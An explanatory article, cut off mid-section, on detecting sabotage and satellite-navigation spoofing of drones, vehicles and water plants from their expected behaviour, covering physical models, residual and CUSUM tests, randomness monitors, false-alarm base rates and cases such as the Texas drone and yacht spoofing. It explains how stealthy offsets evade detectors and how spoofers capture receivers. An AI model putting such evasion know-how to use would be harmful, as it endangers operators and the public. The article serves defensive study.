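# Detecting sabotage and spoofing of autonomous systems from their expected behaviour

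## What counts as sabotage, spoofing and expected behaviour

An autonomous system is a machine that takes in information about its surroundings, works out a response and carries it out without a person directing each step. Examples include drones, self-driving cars and the controllers of water-treatment plants. A saboteur can alter such a machine, or an outsider can feed it false information, without anything looking broken. One way to catch them is to compare what the machine does with what it should be doing, and treat a mismatch as a sign of possible interference.

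*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a water tank whose level should rise when a controller opens the intake valve. If the level stays the same, there may be a problem with the controller, the valve or the level sensor. This expectation comes from physics, which an attacker cannot change. However, the unchanged level does not show which part is at fault or whether anyone meant harm.

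### The control loop and its three points of attack

In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an autonomous system as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. The ICRC found no clear technical line between "automated" and "autonomous" machines and used "autonomous" for any system that interacts with its environment, so the term covers a water plant.

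Urbina and colleagues divide the loop more finely. A physical quantity, such as the acidity of the water, has a true value *z*, and a sensor reports a value *y*. The controller applies its rule *K* to *y* and issues a command *u*. An actuator, such as a pump, valve or motor, turns the command into a physical change *v*, which alters the water, and the sensor measures again. Ignoring noise, a healthy loop has *y* equal to *z*, *u* equal to *K*(*y*), and *v* equal to *u*, and an attacker can break any of these equalities.

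- **False sensor readings (*y* differs from *z*).** In a room-sized water-treatment testbed, the controller switched an acid pump on when the pH rose above 7.05 and off when it fell below 6.95. The researchers inserted a device into the plant's network and sent the controller a falsely high pH. The controller followed its rule correctly, kept the pump running and drove the water towards an acidity that would damage the filter membranes and pipes.
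- **A compromised controller (*u* differs from *K*(*y*)).** The readings are true but the commands no longer follow from them. Urbina and colleagues mention Stuxnet, the sabotage of centrifuges through their rotation frequency, among the attacks that motivated their work on false sensor and control signals.
- **Disobedient actuators (*v* differs from *u*).** In a second attack on the testbed, the pump ignored the controller's "off" commands and sent back messages that it was off, while it went on dosing acid.

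In the pump attack, the reported pump state matched the command, but the water's behaviour matched neither. A check that compared commands with status messages would therefore have missed the attack.

For vehicles, the same loop has more stages. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a survey of sensor spoofing, splits it into perception, planning and control. Perception estimates both the vehicle's own state, such as position and speed, and the state of its surroundings, such as obstacles and lanes. What an observer would see depends heavily on which estimate the attacker corrupts. False data from a drone's motion sensors can destabilise it and bring it down at once. A phantom obstacle can make a car brake hard on a motorway. But small, continuous shifts in the position a vehicle gets from satellite navigation can guide it to the wrong destination without it behaving oddly at any single moment.

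### Sabotage, spoofing, jamming and innocent faults

Sabotage, or tampering, means deliberately altering a system's hardware, software, data or commands so that it fails or serves someone else. For example, after an operator has prepared a delivery drone for take-off, someone with access to it could change its stored landing point or plant a logic bomb (code that stays inactive until a set condition is met) that cuts a motor over a chosen street.

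Spoofing feeds a machine false signals or scenes, which it processes as real, without altering the machine itself. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports Lithuania's statement in May 2026 that Russia was using spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. Transmitters in Kaliningrad broadcast counterfeit satellite signals stronger than the genuine ones, and a receiver that locks on to them computes a false position. Lithuania counted 36 such transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. These figures come from one government in a region close to a war, but the mechanism is not disputed. A spoofed drone's receiver, autopilot and motors may all be working properly while it flies to the wrong place.

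Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Ivo Müürsepp, an electronics researcher at Tallinn University of Technology, compared it in taz's *Elektronische Kriegsführung* to someone shouting next to a person who is whispering directions to you. Satellite signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive weak, so jamming them takes no special equipment. Jamming leaves a drone without a usable satellite position, whereas spoofing gives it a false position that may look correct. Xu and colleagues left jamming out of their survey partly because it is crude, generally not stealthy and easy to detect.

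Both are now common hazards outside the battlefield. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) estimates that satellite spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500 per cent between January and August 2024, as Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*.

An innocent fault makes a system depart from its expected behaviour without anyone intending it. On 14 July 2023 an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. Many were out of position shortly after launch, according to the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*. Drones collided and fell into the water, and the operator lost 427 of them. The cause was wind (Australian Aviation, *Wind caused 427 drones to plummet into Yarra River*). DroneXL (2025) noted in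 its account of the ATSB report that nobody had checked the wind speed at altitude.

These categories can overlap. The researchers at the water plant had to tamper with its network to spoof a pH reading. The same behaviour also often has several possible causes. In the summer of 2026, a drone entered Bulgaria from Romania and exploded about a kilometre from a compressor station on the Trans-Balkan gas pipeline. Bulgaria's defence ministry was fairly sure that it was a Maya, a type that Ukrainian forces use, and the government said the incursion was probably a mistake. Spoofing, jamming, a fault or bad programming could each send a drone into the wrong country.

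### Misleading a system through its environment

An attacker can hack a self-driving car by changing its environment, without breaking in to change its code or data. Engineers call this "passive hacking", according to the philosopher David Danks in *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, an interview with the magazine Increment. He gives the example of a few pieces of tape on a stop sign, which will make the perception software of many self-driving cars classify it as a speed limit sign. Xu and colleagues likewise define the attacker as someone who cannot reach the vehicle or its settings and can only alter its surroundings or interfere with its sensor data.

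Checking components would not reveal the attack with the taped sign. The camera records the scene accurately, the software processes the image as it always does, and the brakes and motor respond correctly to their commands. Taken literally, all three equalities of the control loop hold, yet the car drives through a junction where it should have stopped. Detecting the error requires an expectation from outside the loop, which could come from a map that has a stop sign at that corner or a passenger who can see the sign.

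In *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), Danks explains why he expects this to matter most in war. Placing tape where it will fool a system takes careful work, so a civilian designer might hope that it won't happen in everyday use. An enemy has the time and the motive to do it. Armed forces also most want autonomous machines in places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy tends to have the most control over the surroundings. Better cybersecurity does not remove the problem, and in the interview Danks suggests the more modest aim of making deception no longer worthwhile for the adversary.

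In the article, he proposes keeping people involved because these tricks rarely fool them. A person would not mistake a turtle for a rifle because a few pixels had changed. That seems right for scenes people can look at, but it does not apply to signals outside human senses. Xu and colleagues recorded that victims could notice stickers but not counterfeit satellite signals. An operator whose map shows a drone at its reported position will see it where the spoofer wants it to appear.

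### Three kinds of observer

An expectation has to sit somewhere, and it can sit in an onboard monitor, in ground software or in a human operator.

An onboard monitor is a program that runs on the machine it checks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes one that estimates a robot's state and compares the estimate with sensor and actuator data. On two mobile robots, it identified sensor spoofing, logic bombs and physical jamming with little delay. Such a monitor has fast access to everything on board, but a saboteur who can rewrite the flight software may also be able to rewrite the monitor. It also needs evidence that the attacker does not control. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes researchers at East Texas A&M University who looked for signs of spoofing in how a drone moved and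 left all satellite-positioning data out of the comparison.

Ground software has the mission plan and can compare many aircraft at once, but it depends on what they transmit. A human operator may lack the software's speed and data, but can look at the sky and knows the purpose of the flight.

In Melbourne, the ground software displayed multiple errors and the pilot could see drones out of place, but the swarm still began its automatic move towards the show area. The pilot knew enough about the expected behaviour to tell that something was wrong, but did not know that the software could display the wind speed, which would have explained the problem. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add visual and audible alerts. In *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025), it also stressed that operators need to be familiar with all the functions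 and data their system offers.

### Predictability, reliability and understandability

The ICRC uses "reliability" to mean how often a system fails, and "predictability" to mean knowledge of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Predictability in the narrow sense means that a person can foresee how the machine will carry out its task, and in the broad sense that they can foresee the outcome.

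A weapon can follow a fixed rule reliably even when its user cannot predict what it will hit. A landmine may detonate every time something above a certain weight presses on it, which makes it highly predictable in the narrow sense, but whoever laid it does not know who will step on it, or when. The ICRC makes the same point about loitering weapons that circle an area and attack any radar with a given signature, since the user knows this rule but not which radar they will hit. If an enemy lured such a weapon to a decoy transmitter, the user could not tell from the choice of target alone, having had no particular target in mind.

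Reliability does not protect a system against false inputs. A navigation unit that has never failed in a thousand flights will just as dependably take a drone to a spoofed destination. A system may also be predictable in its general functioning and still break down often. Sabotage or spoofing of such a system is hard to distinguish from ordinary faults, because many of its departures from expected behaviour will be innocent.

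According to the ICRC, a machine's predictability depends on its environment, how it interacts with that environment and the complexity of its task. It also depends on the observer. In his interview with Increment, Danks defines autonomous weapons as those whose behaviour the person deploying them cannot fully foresee. The engineer who wrote the software, or an attacker who has studied it, may foresee behaviour that surprises the soldier.

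Understandability is how well a person can grasp why a system does what it does. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, pairs the demand that AI do what people expect with the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A system can meet the first demand without meeting the second. For example, a pilot may know from long experience that a drone always climbs before it turns for home, without knowing why.

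Whether that kind of knowledge is enough depends on how familiar the situation is. In *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish trust based on knowing what a system will do, which works in known contexts, from trust based on knowing why, which extends to new ones. If the drone turns without climbing, a pilot who knows that it normally climbs to clear trees, and sees none, has an innocent explanation, while a pilot who knows only the habit has no way to judge the anomaly. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, puts more weight on prediction. He argues that soldiers in a well-drilled team can work safely with a system whose behaviour they reliably foresee, even if they can't fully explain it. People disagree about how much predictability and how much explanation armed forces should demand.

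### Trajectories, choices and outcomes

Expectations also differ in how specific they are. The most specific concern a trajectory, the path of some quantity through time. A drone in a light show has an assigned place in the formation, so an error of a few metres is already evidence, and software can base an alarm on the gap between predicted and observed position. Even without an assigned path, a sudden jump in position can be enough to raise suspicion. Müürsepp says that a pilot who was over the Baltic a moment ago, and whose instruments now show a position in Finland, will probably suspect spoofing, but that deception which is gradual from the start is really hard to spot.

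Looser expectations concern only which action a system chooses. A passenger in a self-driving car cannot predict its exact speed or its line through a bend, but does expect it to stop at a stop sign. Many trajectories meet that expectation, so an attacker can change the car's path without violating it, provided the car still stops.

Sometimes the operator can specify only an outcome. Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to "Clear this room of hostile forces". The operator does not know in advance how the robot will move through the room, or even what it will treat as hostile. An odd route is then weak evidence of tampering, because no particular route was expected, and the operator may not discover that the robot has misjudged who is hostile until it acts on that judgement. In a milder case described by Harrison, a rescue team sends a drone to sweep a ridge for a missing hiker, and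 a false satellite signal takes it into the next valley. If the team expects only a report on whether the hiker is there, it will have no reason for suspicion when the drone searches the wrong valley and finds nobody.

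## Predicting normal behaviour and measuring departures from it

Software detects abnormal behaviour by comparing a model's numerical prediction with a sensor reading, such as where a drone should be at a given second and where its receiver puts it. An expectation such as "the drone will search the ridge" is too vague for this comparison. A statistical test determines whether the difference between the prediction and the reading is large enough, or lasts long enough, to justify an alarm. The quality of the model matters at least as much as the test, because every error in the prediction looks like a departure from normal behaviour.

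### Equations of motion

Where engineers know the physics, they can write the model down. In the water-treatment testbed of Urbina and colleagues, the level *h* in a tank changes each second by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the area of the tank's base:

*h*(*k*+1) = *h*(*k*) + (*Q*in − *Q*out) / Area

This needs only the area and the flow rates through an open valve and a running pump. The result was accurate enough that the researchers saw no need to try another model.

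A quadcopter takes more work. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, describe a detector for drones and cars that uses twelve equations for a quadcopter, covering its position, speed, tilt and rotation. One of them gives the vertical acceleration:

(*c*/*m*) × (Ω₁² + Ω₂² + Ω₃² + Ω₄²) × cos φ × cos θ − *g*

The four Ω terms are the rotor speeds, φ and θ are the angles of tilt, *m* is the mass, *g* is gravity, and *c* is a thrust factor that converts rotor speed into lift. The same twelve equations fit any commercial quadcopter. Only seven numbers change from one model to the next: the mass, the length of the arms, the thrust factor, a drag factor and three moments of inertia, which measure how hard the drone is to rotate about each axis. To find these numbers, the researchers flew a few simple missions and recorded the rotor commands and the sensor readings. Software then searched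 for the values that minimised the sum of squared errors between the equations' predictions and the recordings.

They consider one such calibration per drone enough, which is true as long as the drone stays the same. Suppose a drone weighed 2 kg at calibration and now carries a 200-gram parcel. To hover, its rotors have to lift 2.2 kg. From those rotor speeds, a model still set to 2 kg would predict an upward acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared, even though the drone is hovering. A chipped propeller causes an error in the same direction, because it gives less lift at the same speed and the rotors have to spin faster to keep the drone in the air. Thin air reduces the lift of all four rotors, so a drone calibrated on a cool coast would depart from its model as soon as it took off from a hot plateau. The twelve equations also have no term for wind.

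Akowuah and Kong, who survey this kind of detection for vehicles, define a physical invariant as a property that always holds because the system follows immutable physical laws. The coefficients used with those laws can change, since they describe one machine in its condition at the time of measurement. Quinonez and colleagues note that no model is complete, since a drone would not need sensors if we knew exactly how it would respond to its commands.

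### Models fitted to recordings

Often nobody has the equations, or the plant is too large for anyone to write them all down. The model then has to come from recorded data. The simplest kind is autoregressive, which means that it predicts the next reading of a sensor as a weighted sum of its last *N* readings:

ŷ(*k*+1) = α₀ + α₁*y*(*k*) + α₂*y*(*k*−1) + … + α*N* *y*(*k*−*N*+1)

Here ŷ is the predicted value, and the weights α are those that fit the recording best. Urbina and colleagues tried such models on a working water facility in the United States, from which they had captured more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic. Of the signals between its central computer and over 100 controllers, 91.5 per cent were constant and 5.3 per cent took only discrete values. They fitted autoregressive models to the remaining 3.2 per cent, which varied continuously. The method suits such a facility because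 the analyst does not have to know what each signal measures.

Its weakness is that it leaves out the commands. After a minute of straight flight, an autoregressive model predicts more straight flight, so a turn that the autopilot ordered produces a large error. A linear state-space model includes the commands:

*x*(*k*+1) = *A x*(*k*) + *B u*(*k*) + noise

*y*(*k*) = *C x*(*k*) + *D u*(*k*) + noise

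Here *x* is the state, a list of quantities that describe the system at one moment, such as position and speed. The matrix *A* advances the state by one time step, *B* adds the effect of the command *u*, and *C* picks out what the sensors measure. *D* is usually zero, because a command rarely affects a reading in the same instant. In the simplest vehicle example, with a time step of 0.1 seconds, the new position is the old position plus 0.1 times the speed, and the new speed is the old speed plus 0.1 times the commanded acceleration.

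Fitting a state-space model requires simultaneous recordings of commands and readings, which are harder to get than readings alone but seem to be worth the trouble. When Urbina and colleagues simulated the frequency control of a power grid, an attacker who had to stay undetected could do roughly a tenth as much damage if the detector used a state-space model instead of an autoregressive one.

A linear model can still be a poor fit. For the acidity of the water in their testbed, the same researchers began with a very rough rule that the pH falls by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the acid pump switches on, and rises by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switches off. The actual pH changes less regularly, and they later fitted nonlinear models that followed it more closely. A fitted model of any form covers only the conditions in the recording, so if the plant never ran at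 half load during the recording, the model's predictions at half load are guesswork.

Small errors would pile up if the software only ever calculated forwards from the starting point. Detectors therefore correct their estimate of the state with each new reading, usually by means of a Kalman filter:

x̂(*k*+1) = *A* x̂(*k*) + *B u*(*k*) + *L* (*y*(*k*) − *C* x̂(*k*))

The last term moves the estimate towards the reading by a fraction *L* of the difference between them, and *L* depends on how noisy the sensor is compared with the model. This keeps the prediction close to reality when the readings are accurate, but each false reading pulls the next prediction towards the false value.

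### Control invariants for vehicles

The twelve equations in *SAVIOR* take the rotor speeds as input. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) start one stage earlier, with the autopilot's target. If the target is a roll angle of 30 degrees, their model predicts how the drone's actual roll angle will move towards it. The model therefore covers the control software as well as the airframe. They call its equations control invariants.

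The researchers build the models by combining textbook equations for the type of vehicle with a standard control rule, which corrects an error according to its current size, its accumulated past and its rate of change. All quadcopters share one template, and all ground rovers share another. A few flights provide enough data to fill in the coefficients. The researchers then insert a short check into the autopilot's main loop. On each pass, it adds the difference between the predicted and measured angles to a running sum. It raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit before a set period ends and the sum resets to zero.

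For one small quadcopter, the IRIS+, the period was 2.6 seconds and the limit on the summed roll error was 91 degrees. The researchers set the period to the longest delay they found between the model and the real drone in ordinary manoeuvres, and the limit to the largest summed error in their recorded missions.

A sound attack on an IRIS+ drone demonstrates the method. A gyroscope, which measures rotation, gives erratic readings when someone plays a tone at its resonant frequency. The drone was flying between two waypoints when the noise started. The measured roll angle began to swing, the autopilot tried to correct swings that were not real, and the drone lost its balance and crashed. The predicted angle moved much less, because a drone of that weight and shape, under that controller, could not have rolled that way.

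Choi and colleagues list the sources of model error when there is no attack: gusts and temperature, small structural differences between vehicles of one type, and real autopilots that are more sophisticated than the standard rule. They report no false alarms in normal operation on eleven vehicles, but they had set the limit at the largest error seen in normal missions, so similar missions should stay below it anyway. They also expect severe disturbances and unusual manoeuvres to cause alarms, and call this reasonable. That may be true for a test fleet, but an operator flying into a storm would have to treat each of these alarms as a possible attack.

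Choi and colleagues argue that a simple model is accurate enough, because an outsider who doesn't know the drone's weight, settings or current orders will cause errors far larger than the model's own. Quinonez and colleagues disagree. They flew a drone to three positions in turn at a height of 15 metres and compared a linear filter with one based on their twelve equations. The linear filter made larger errors, particularly when the target changed suddenly. With larger errors, the operator has to set a higher limit, so weak attacks take longer to trigger it or never do. The two groups disagree because Quinonez and colleagues design for an attacker who knows the vehicle well, whom Choi and colleagues exclude.

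In demonstrations, *SAVIOR* raised an alarm 0.2 seconds after false satellite positions began to reach a drone, and 0.1 seconds after a false camera image abruptly shifted the lane ahead of a model car by half a metre. But the researchers carried out both attacks with software planted inside the vehicle. Sudden jumps are also the easiest for any of these detectors to catch, so these times are a poor guide to how *SAVIOR* would perform against a deception that starts gently.

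### Learned profiles and mission plans

A learned baseline needs no equations. In *Detecting Cyber-Physical Threats Against Autonomous Robotic Systems in Routine Missions*, a doctoral project funded by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Bezemskij (2017) had a small robotic vehicle record its own data streams while it was not under attack. The software then looked for departures from the recorded patterns, which included each sensor's noise level. It treated every sensor, including the compass, as a stream of numbers, regardless of what the sensor measured.

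Because the method ignores the meaning of the data, the same software can run on very different vehicles and can relearn after a sensor upgrade. Bezemskij accepts that this may make it less accurate than a detector built for one machine or one attack. He also says the method is suitable only for routine missions. An unfamiliar pattern is informative on a patrol that covers the same ground every day, but much less so on a first flight over a new country, where nearly every pattern is unfamiliar.

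Quinonez and colleagues raise different objections to learned baselines. A neural network trained on drone flights may learn dynamics that no real drone has. It also offers no explanation of an alarm, whereas an equation that fails at least shows which quantity went wrong. Choi and colleagues add that learning methods need much more data than filling in a template. These objections are fair for flight dynamics, where good equations exist, but weaker for something like compass noise, which has no textbook equation.

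A mission plan gives expectations on a larger scale. It may fix the waypoints, a corridor around the route and an arrival time at each point, and software can check all of these without a model of the rotors. Arrival times are harder to use because they vary with the wind. A drone with an airspeed of 15 metres per second covers a 6-kilometre leg in 400 seconds in still air, but takes 600 seconds against a headwind of 5 metres per second. An alarm for arriving one minute late would go off on breezy days unless the software also had the wind speed, while one that allowed for any likely wind would let an attacker delay the drone by more than three minutes undetected. Heavy loads and weak batteries also slow a drone down. In a new theatre, the planners may have no earlier flights from which to judge what delay is normal.

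The route check has a different weakness. It usually relies on the position the vehicle reports, and a spoofed drone reports a false one. To detect the spoofing, the check needs a position from another source, such as radar.

### From residual to alarm

The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual:

*r*(*k*) = *y*(*k*) − ŷ(*k*)

When nothing is wrong and the model is good, residuals are just noise around zero. For example, a drone might check its east–west position once a second and have residuals that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres.

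A stateless test checks each residual on its own and raises an alarm whenever |*r*(*k*)| exceeds a limit. With a limit of 6 metres, three times the standard deviation, noise alone will set off the alarm about once in 370 checks, or roughly every six minutes. If someone feeds the drone false positions that are always 3 metres east of the prediction, every residual is 3 metres and the alarm never sounds.

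Three metres may seem harmless, but the filter keeps moving its estimate towards the readings. If it takes up a third of each residual, it shifts the estimate by a metre every second, which comes to 600 metres in ten minutes. (Holding the residual at exactly 3 metres takes an attacker who can calculate the drone's prediction. If the usual noise came on top of the 3 metres, the residual would pass the 6-metre limit about once in 15 checks, and an operator who counted alarms would notice the change.)

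A stateful test adds residuals up over time. The usual one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which starts at zero and follows the rule

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

with an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold, after which the sum starts again from zero. The constant *b* is there to stop noise from accumulating. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average size of a healthy residual is about 1.6 metres. Setting *b* to 2 metres therefore takes away slightly more per check than noise adds, and the sum keeps falling back towards zero. A steady residual of 3 metres adds 1 metre per check. With a threshold of 10 metres, *S* reaches 10 at the tenth check and passes it at the eleventh, so the alarm comes after eleven seconds.

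By a standard approximation, noise alone would set off this CUSUM test roughly once in a thousand checks, so it also gives fewer false alarms than the stateless 6-metre limit. However, it detects some large errors slightly later. A jump of 8 metres exceeds the stateless limit immediately but adds only 6 metres to the sum, so the CUSUM test can't raise an alarm until the next reading. A steady residual of 1.5 metres never accumulates because it is smaller than *b*.

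The running sum that Choi and colleagues use is also stateful, but it restarts at fixed intervals, so a deviation that spans two intervals can stay below the limit in both. Quinonez and colleagues chose CUSUM for this reason. When Urbina and colleagues reviewed the field in 2016, the great majority of published detectors still used stateless tests.

Engineers can also choose comparisons that help identify which part is at fault, which an unexpected reading alone does not show. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017) proposes estimating, from a robot's change in position, which command its motors carried out, and comparing that with the command the controller sent. A mismatch points to the actuators. Where several sensors measure overlapping things, such as a wheel counter and a satellite receiver that both yield a speed, disagreement between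 them points to a sensor. Both comparisons depend on some of the sensors giving correct readings.

### The acid pump

Urbina and colleagues compared a stateless and a stateful test on real equipment, using the two attacks on the water-treatment testbed. They used their rough rule for the pH and set each test's threshold so that the probability of a false alarm was 0.01. When they sent the controller a falsely high pH, both tests raised an alarm, but only the stateful test raised one when the pump kept dosing acid while reporting that it was off.

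This may be because the rule changes the predicted pH by only 0.1 per step. If the detector records the pump as off when it is on, the predicted pH rises by 0.1 while the actual pH falls by about 0.1, an error of about 0.2 per step. The rule was presumably often wrong by that much in normal operation, since the water's true response is nonlinear and delayed. No single error stood out, but the errors persisted. In the sensor attack, the researchers could insert any pH reading, and one far above the prediction was immediately obvious.

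The stateful test also caught every one of several random attacks, but the researchers warn that this offers little reassurance, because attacks that ignore the detector are easy to devise and catch. The comparison between the two tests is more reliable, since it gave the same result in the testbed, on data from the working water facility and in simulation.

### Residuals that are too orderly

Both tests measure only the size of the residuals. Healthy residuals also fall on either side of zero equally often and come in no particular order. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) presents a monitor that checks for both properties.

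They use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the residuals are balanced around zero. The software ranks the last ℓ residuals from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. Each sum should be close to (ℓ² + ℓ)/4, which is 105 for 20 residuals. If all 20 lie east of the prediction, the sums are 210 and 0. Without spoofing or sabotage, the chance of all 20 falling on the same side is about one in half a million. The test can therefore detect the steady 1.5-metre residual within 20 seconds, while the CUSUM test would never detect it.

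An attacker could restore the balance and still leave a pattern, so the monitor also counts runs, which are stretches in which the residuals keep rising or keep falling. Random data should contain about (2ℓ′ − 1)/3 runs among ℓ′ successive changes. A window of 100 residuals has 99 changes and should have 66 runs, give or take four. A repeating pattern of three rises and a fall gives about 50.

Bonczek and colleagues simulated a ground robot with a false speed reading and set every test to raise an alarm on 5 per cent of checks when nothing was wrong. One attack shifted the residuals slightly to one side, and the other used the pattern of three rises and a fall. The tests raised alarms on the following percentages of checks.

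| | Signed-rank test | Runs test | Stateless limit | CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Shifted residuals | 99.8 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

They then repeated the attacks on a real robot, this time falsifying its heading. The robot drove between four points at 15 centimetres per second and had to stay out of an area marked with red tape. Both attacks took it into the forbidden area without the stateless limit showing anything unusual, but in each case the matching randomness test showed a clear rise in alarms.

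The researchers designed the attacks to evade the size-based tests, and each attack breaks just the property that one of the new tests checks. The experiment therefore shows that such attacks exist and that the monitor can detect them, but not how often it would detect others. The monitor does not limit how large the residuals can grow, so it has to run alongside a size-based test. A longer window lets the monitor detect fainter patterns but makes it slower to react.

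A more serious difficulty is that a slightly wrong model also produces residuals with a regular pattern. The mathematics assumes a linear system with independent random noise. A steady crosswind missing from the model will push the drone the same way at every check, and the unrecorded parcel will shift every vertical residual in the same direction. The tests are good at finding small persistent errors, but most of these errors have innocent causes outdoors.

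### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate per check can be misleading. The drone with the 6-metre limit has a false alarm on only 0.27 per cent of its checks, but it makes 1,200 checks in a 20-minute flight, so about 96 per cent of flights will have at least one false alarm. At 20 checks per second, the rate that Bonczek and colleagues used, the same limit would give a false alarm every 18 or 19 seconds on average. This is why Urbina and colleagues prefer to state the expected time between false alarms, such as one an hour, which an operator can plan around. They measure it by running the system without attacks, for eight hours in the case of the water tank, and dividing the time by the number of alarms.

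To cut the drone's false alarms to about 1 per cent of flights, the stateless limit would have to rise from 6 metres to roughly 9, and the CUSUM threshold from 10 metres to about 20. CUSUM would then take 21 seconds to detect the steady 3-metre residual, instead of 11. These figures assume that the noise is normal and independent from one second to the next. Noise from gusts is neither, so in practice both limits would have to be higher still.

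Even a false alarm rate of 1 per cent may be too high, because attacks are rare. Suppose that one flight in 1,000 comes under attack, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean flights. In 100,000 flights, the detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks and gives 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 flights. So 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real.

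People tend to find this surprising, since a detector that is "95 per cent accurate" sounds as though its alarms should be right 95 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Catching more attacks would barely help, because even with perfect detection only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help more, but for half of all alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on only about one clean flight in 1,050.

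The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the drone flies. Close to a front line, where perhaps one flight in ten meets interference, about 91 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be real. This assumes that its false alarm rate stays at the 1 per cent its makers measured in their own tests. If stronger winds, heavier loads and worn propellers pushed the rate up to 10 per cent, only about half of the alarms would be real.

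## Detecting false satellite navigation signals

False satellite positions are hard to detect with tests based on residuals, because most vehicles use the satellite position to keep their own predictions accurate. An attacker who shifts the reading slowly also shifts the prediction. To detect a false position, software has to compare it with evidence that the attacker has not also falsified. Motion sensors, clocks, cameras and other vehicles can supply such evidence, but each misses some false positions.

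### From signal delays to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and a description of its own orbit. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The receiver's own clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |*s*ᵢ − *p*| + *c*δ

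where *s*ᵢ is the satellite's position, *p* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light and δ the clock error. A position has three coordinates, so there are four unknowns, and four satellites are enough to solve for them. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so very small changes in arrival time produce large errors in position.

To time a signal, the receiver generates its own copy of the satellite's code, a known sequence of pulses, and shifts the copy until the two match. A tracking loop then keeps them aligned. The civilian GPS codes are public, so anyone with suitable equipment can generate them. A spoofer calculates the signals a receiver would pick up at a false position and transmits them. If they arrive in step with the genuine signals and slightly stronger, the tracking loop follows them as the spoofer shifts their timing, and the receiver registers no interruption. A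 cruder attacker jams the genuine signals first, so that the receiver picks up the counterfeits when it searches again, but this leaves a gap that a monitor can notice.

### The Texas drone and the yacht

On 19 June 2012, a team from the University of Texas captured a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the drone as an unmodified Hornet Mini, representative of those police forces use. It was hovering at about 60 feet when the team, on a hilltop 620 metres away, transmitted counterfeit signals indicating that it was rising. The autopilot compensated by descending, and a safety pilot had to take over to save the drone.

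The drone's navigation filter used an altimeter and ignored the satellite altitude. However, it used the satellite receiver's vertical speed to predict the next height, then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. The altimeter must have shown the drone sinking while the receiver showed it climbing, so the drone had evidence of spoofing. The filter combined the two readings instead of treating the conflict as a warning.

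Crashing the drone was much easier than steering it to a chosen place. To steer it, the attackers would have needed to know its true position to within metres at every moment, and small drones are hard to track on radar.

Ships are easier to track. In June 2013 the same laboratory, led by Todd Humphreys, spoofed the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht, in the Mediterranean. According to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, the team's counterfeit signals started faint and grew until they overpowered the genuine ones. The team then led the ship through slight turns onto a parallel course hundreds of metres from the intended one, and no alarm sounded. Humphreys said everyone could feel the ship turn, but the chart display showed the crew only a straight line.

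The Radionavigation Laboratory's *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) gives the deviation as a mile, but the report from the time is probably more reliable. The transmitter was on the yacht's upper deck. Humphreys said they could have done the same from miles away, but the team did not test that in this experiment.

The drone test grew out of a disputed incident in December 2011, when Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone with only minor damage. An Iranian engineer said that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, leaving it to fly home to Afghanistan by GPS, and had then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals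 and spoofed the civilian ones, if the drone was designed to fall back on them. Neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained the loss when the Texas group's own account, WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), appeared. The damaged undercarriage suggests a rough landing, which a fault could also have caused.

### Inertial sensors and dead reckoning

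The people on the yacht felt the turn because the inner ear senses rotation and acceleration. A vehicle's inertial unit senses both with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Adding up the accelerations gives a speed, and adding up the speeds gives a distance from the last known position. This method, called dead reckoning, needs no outside signal, so a radio transmitter can't falsify it.

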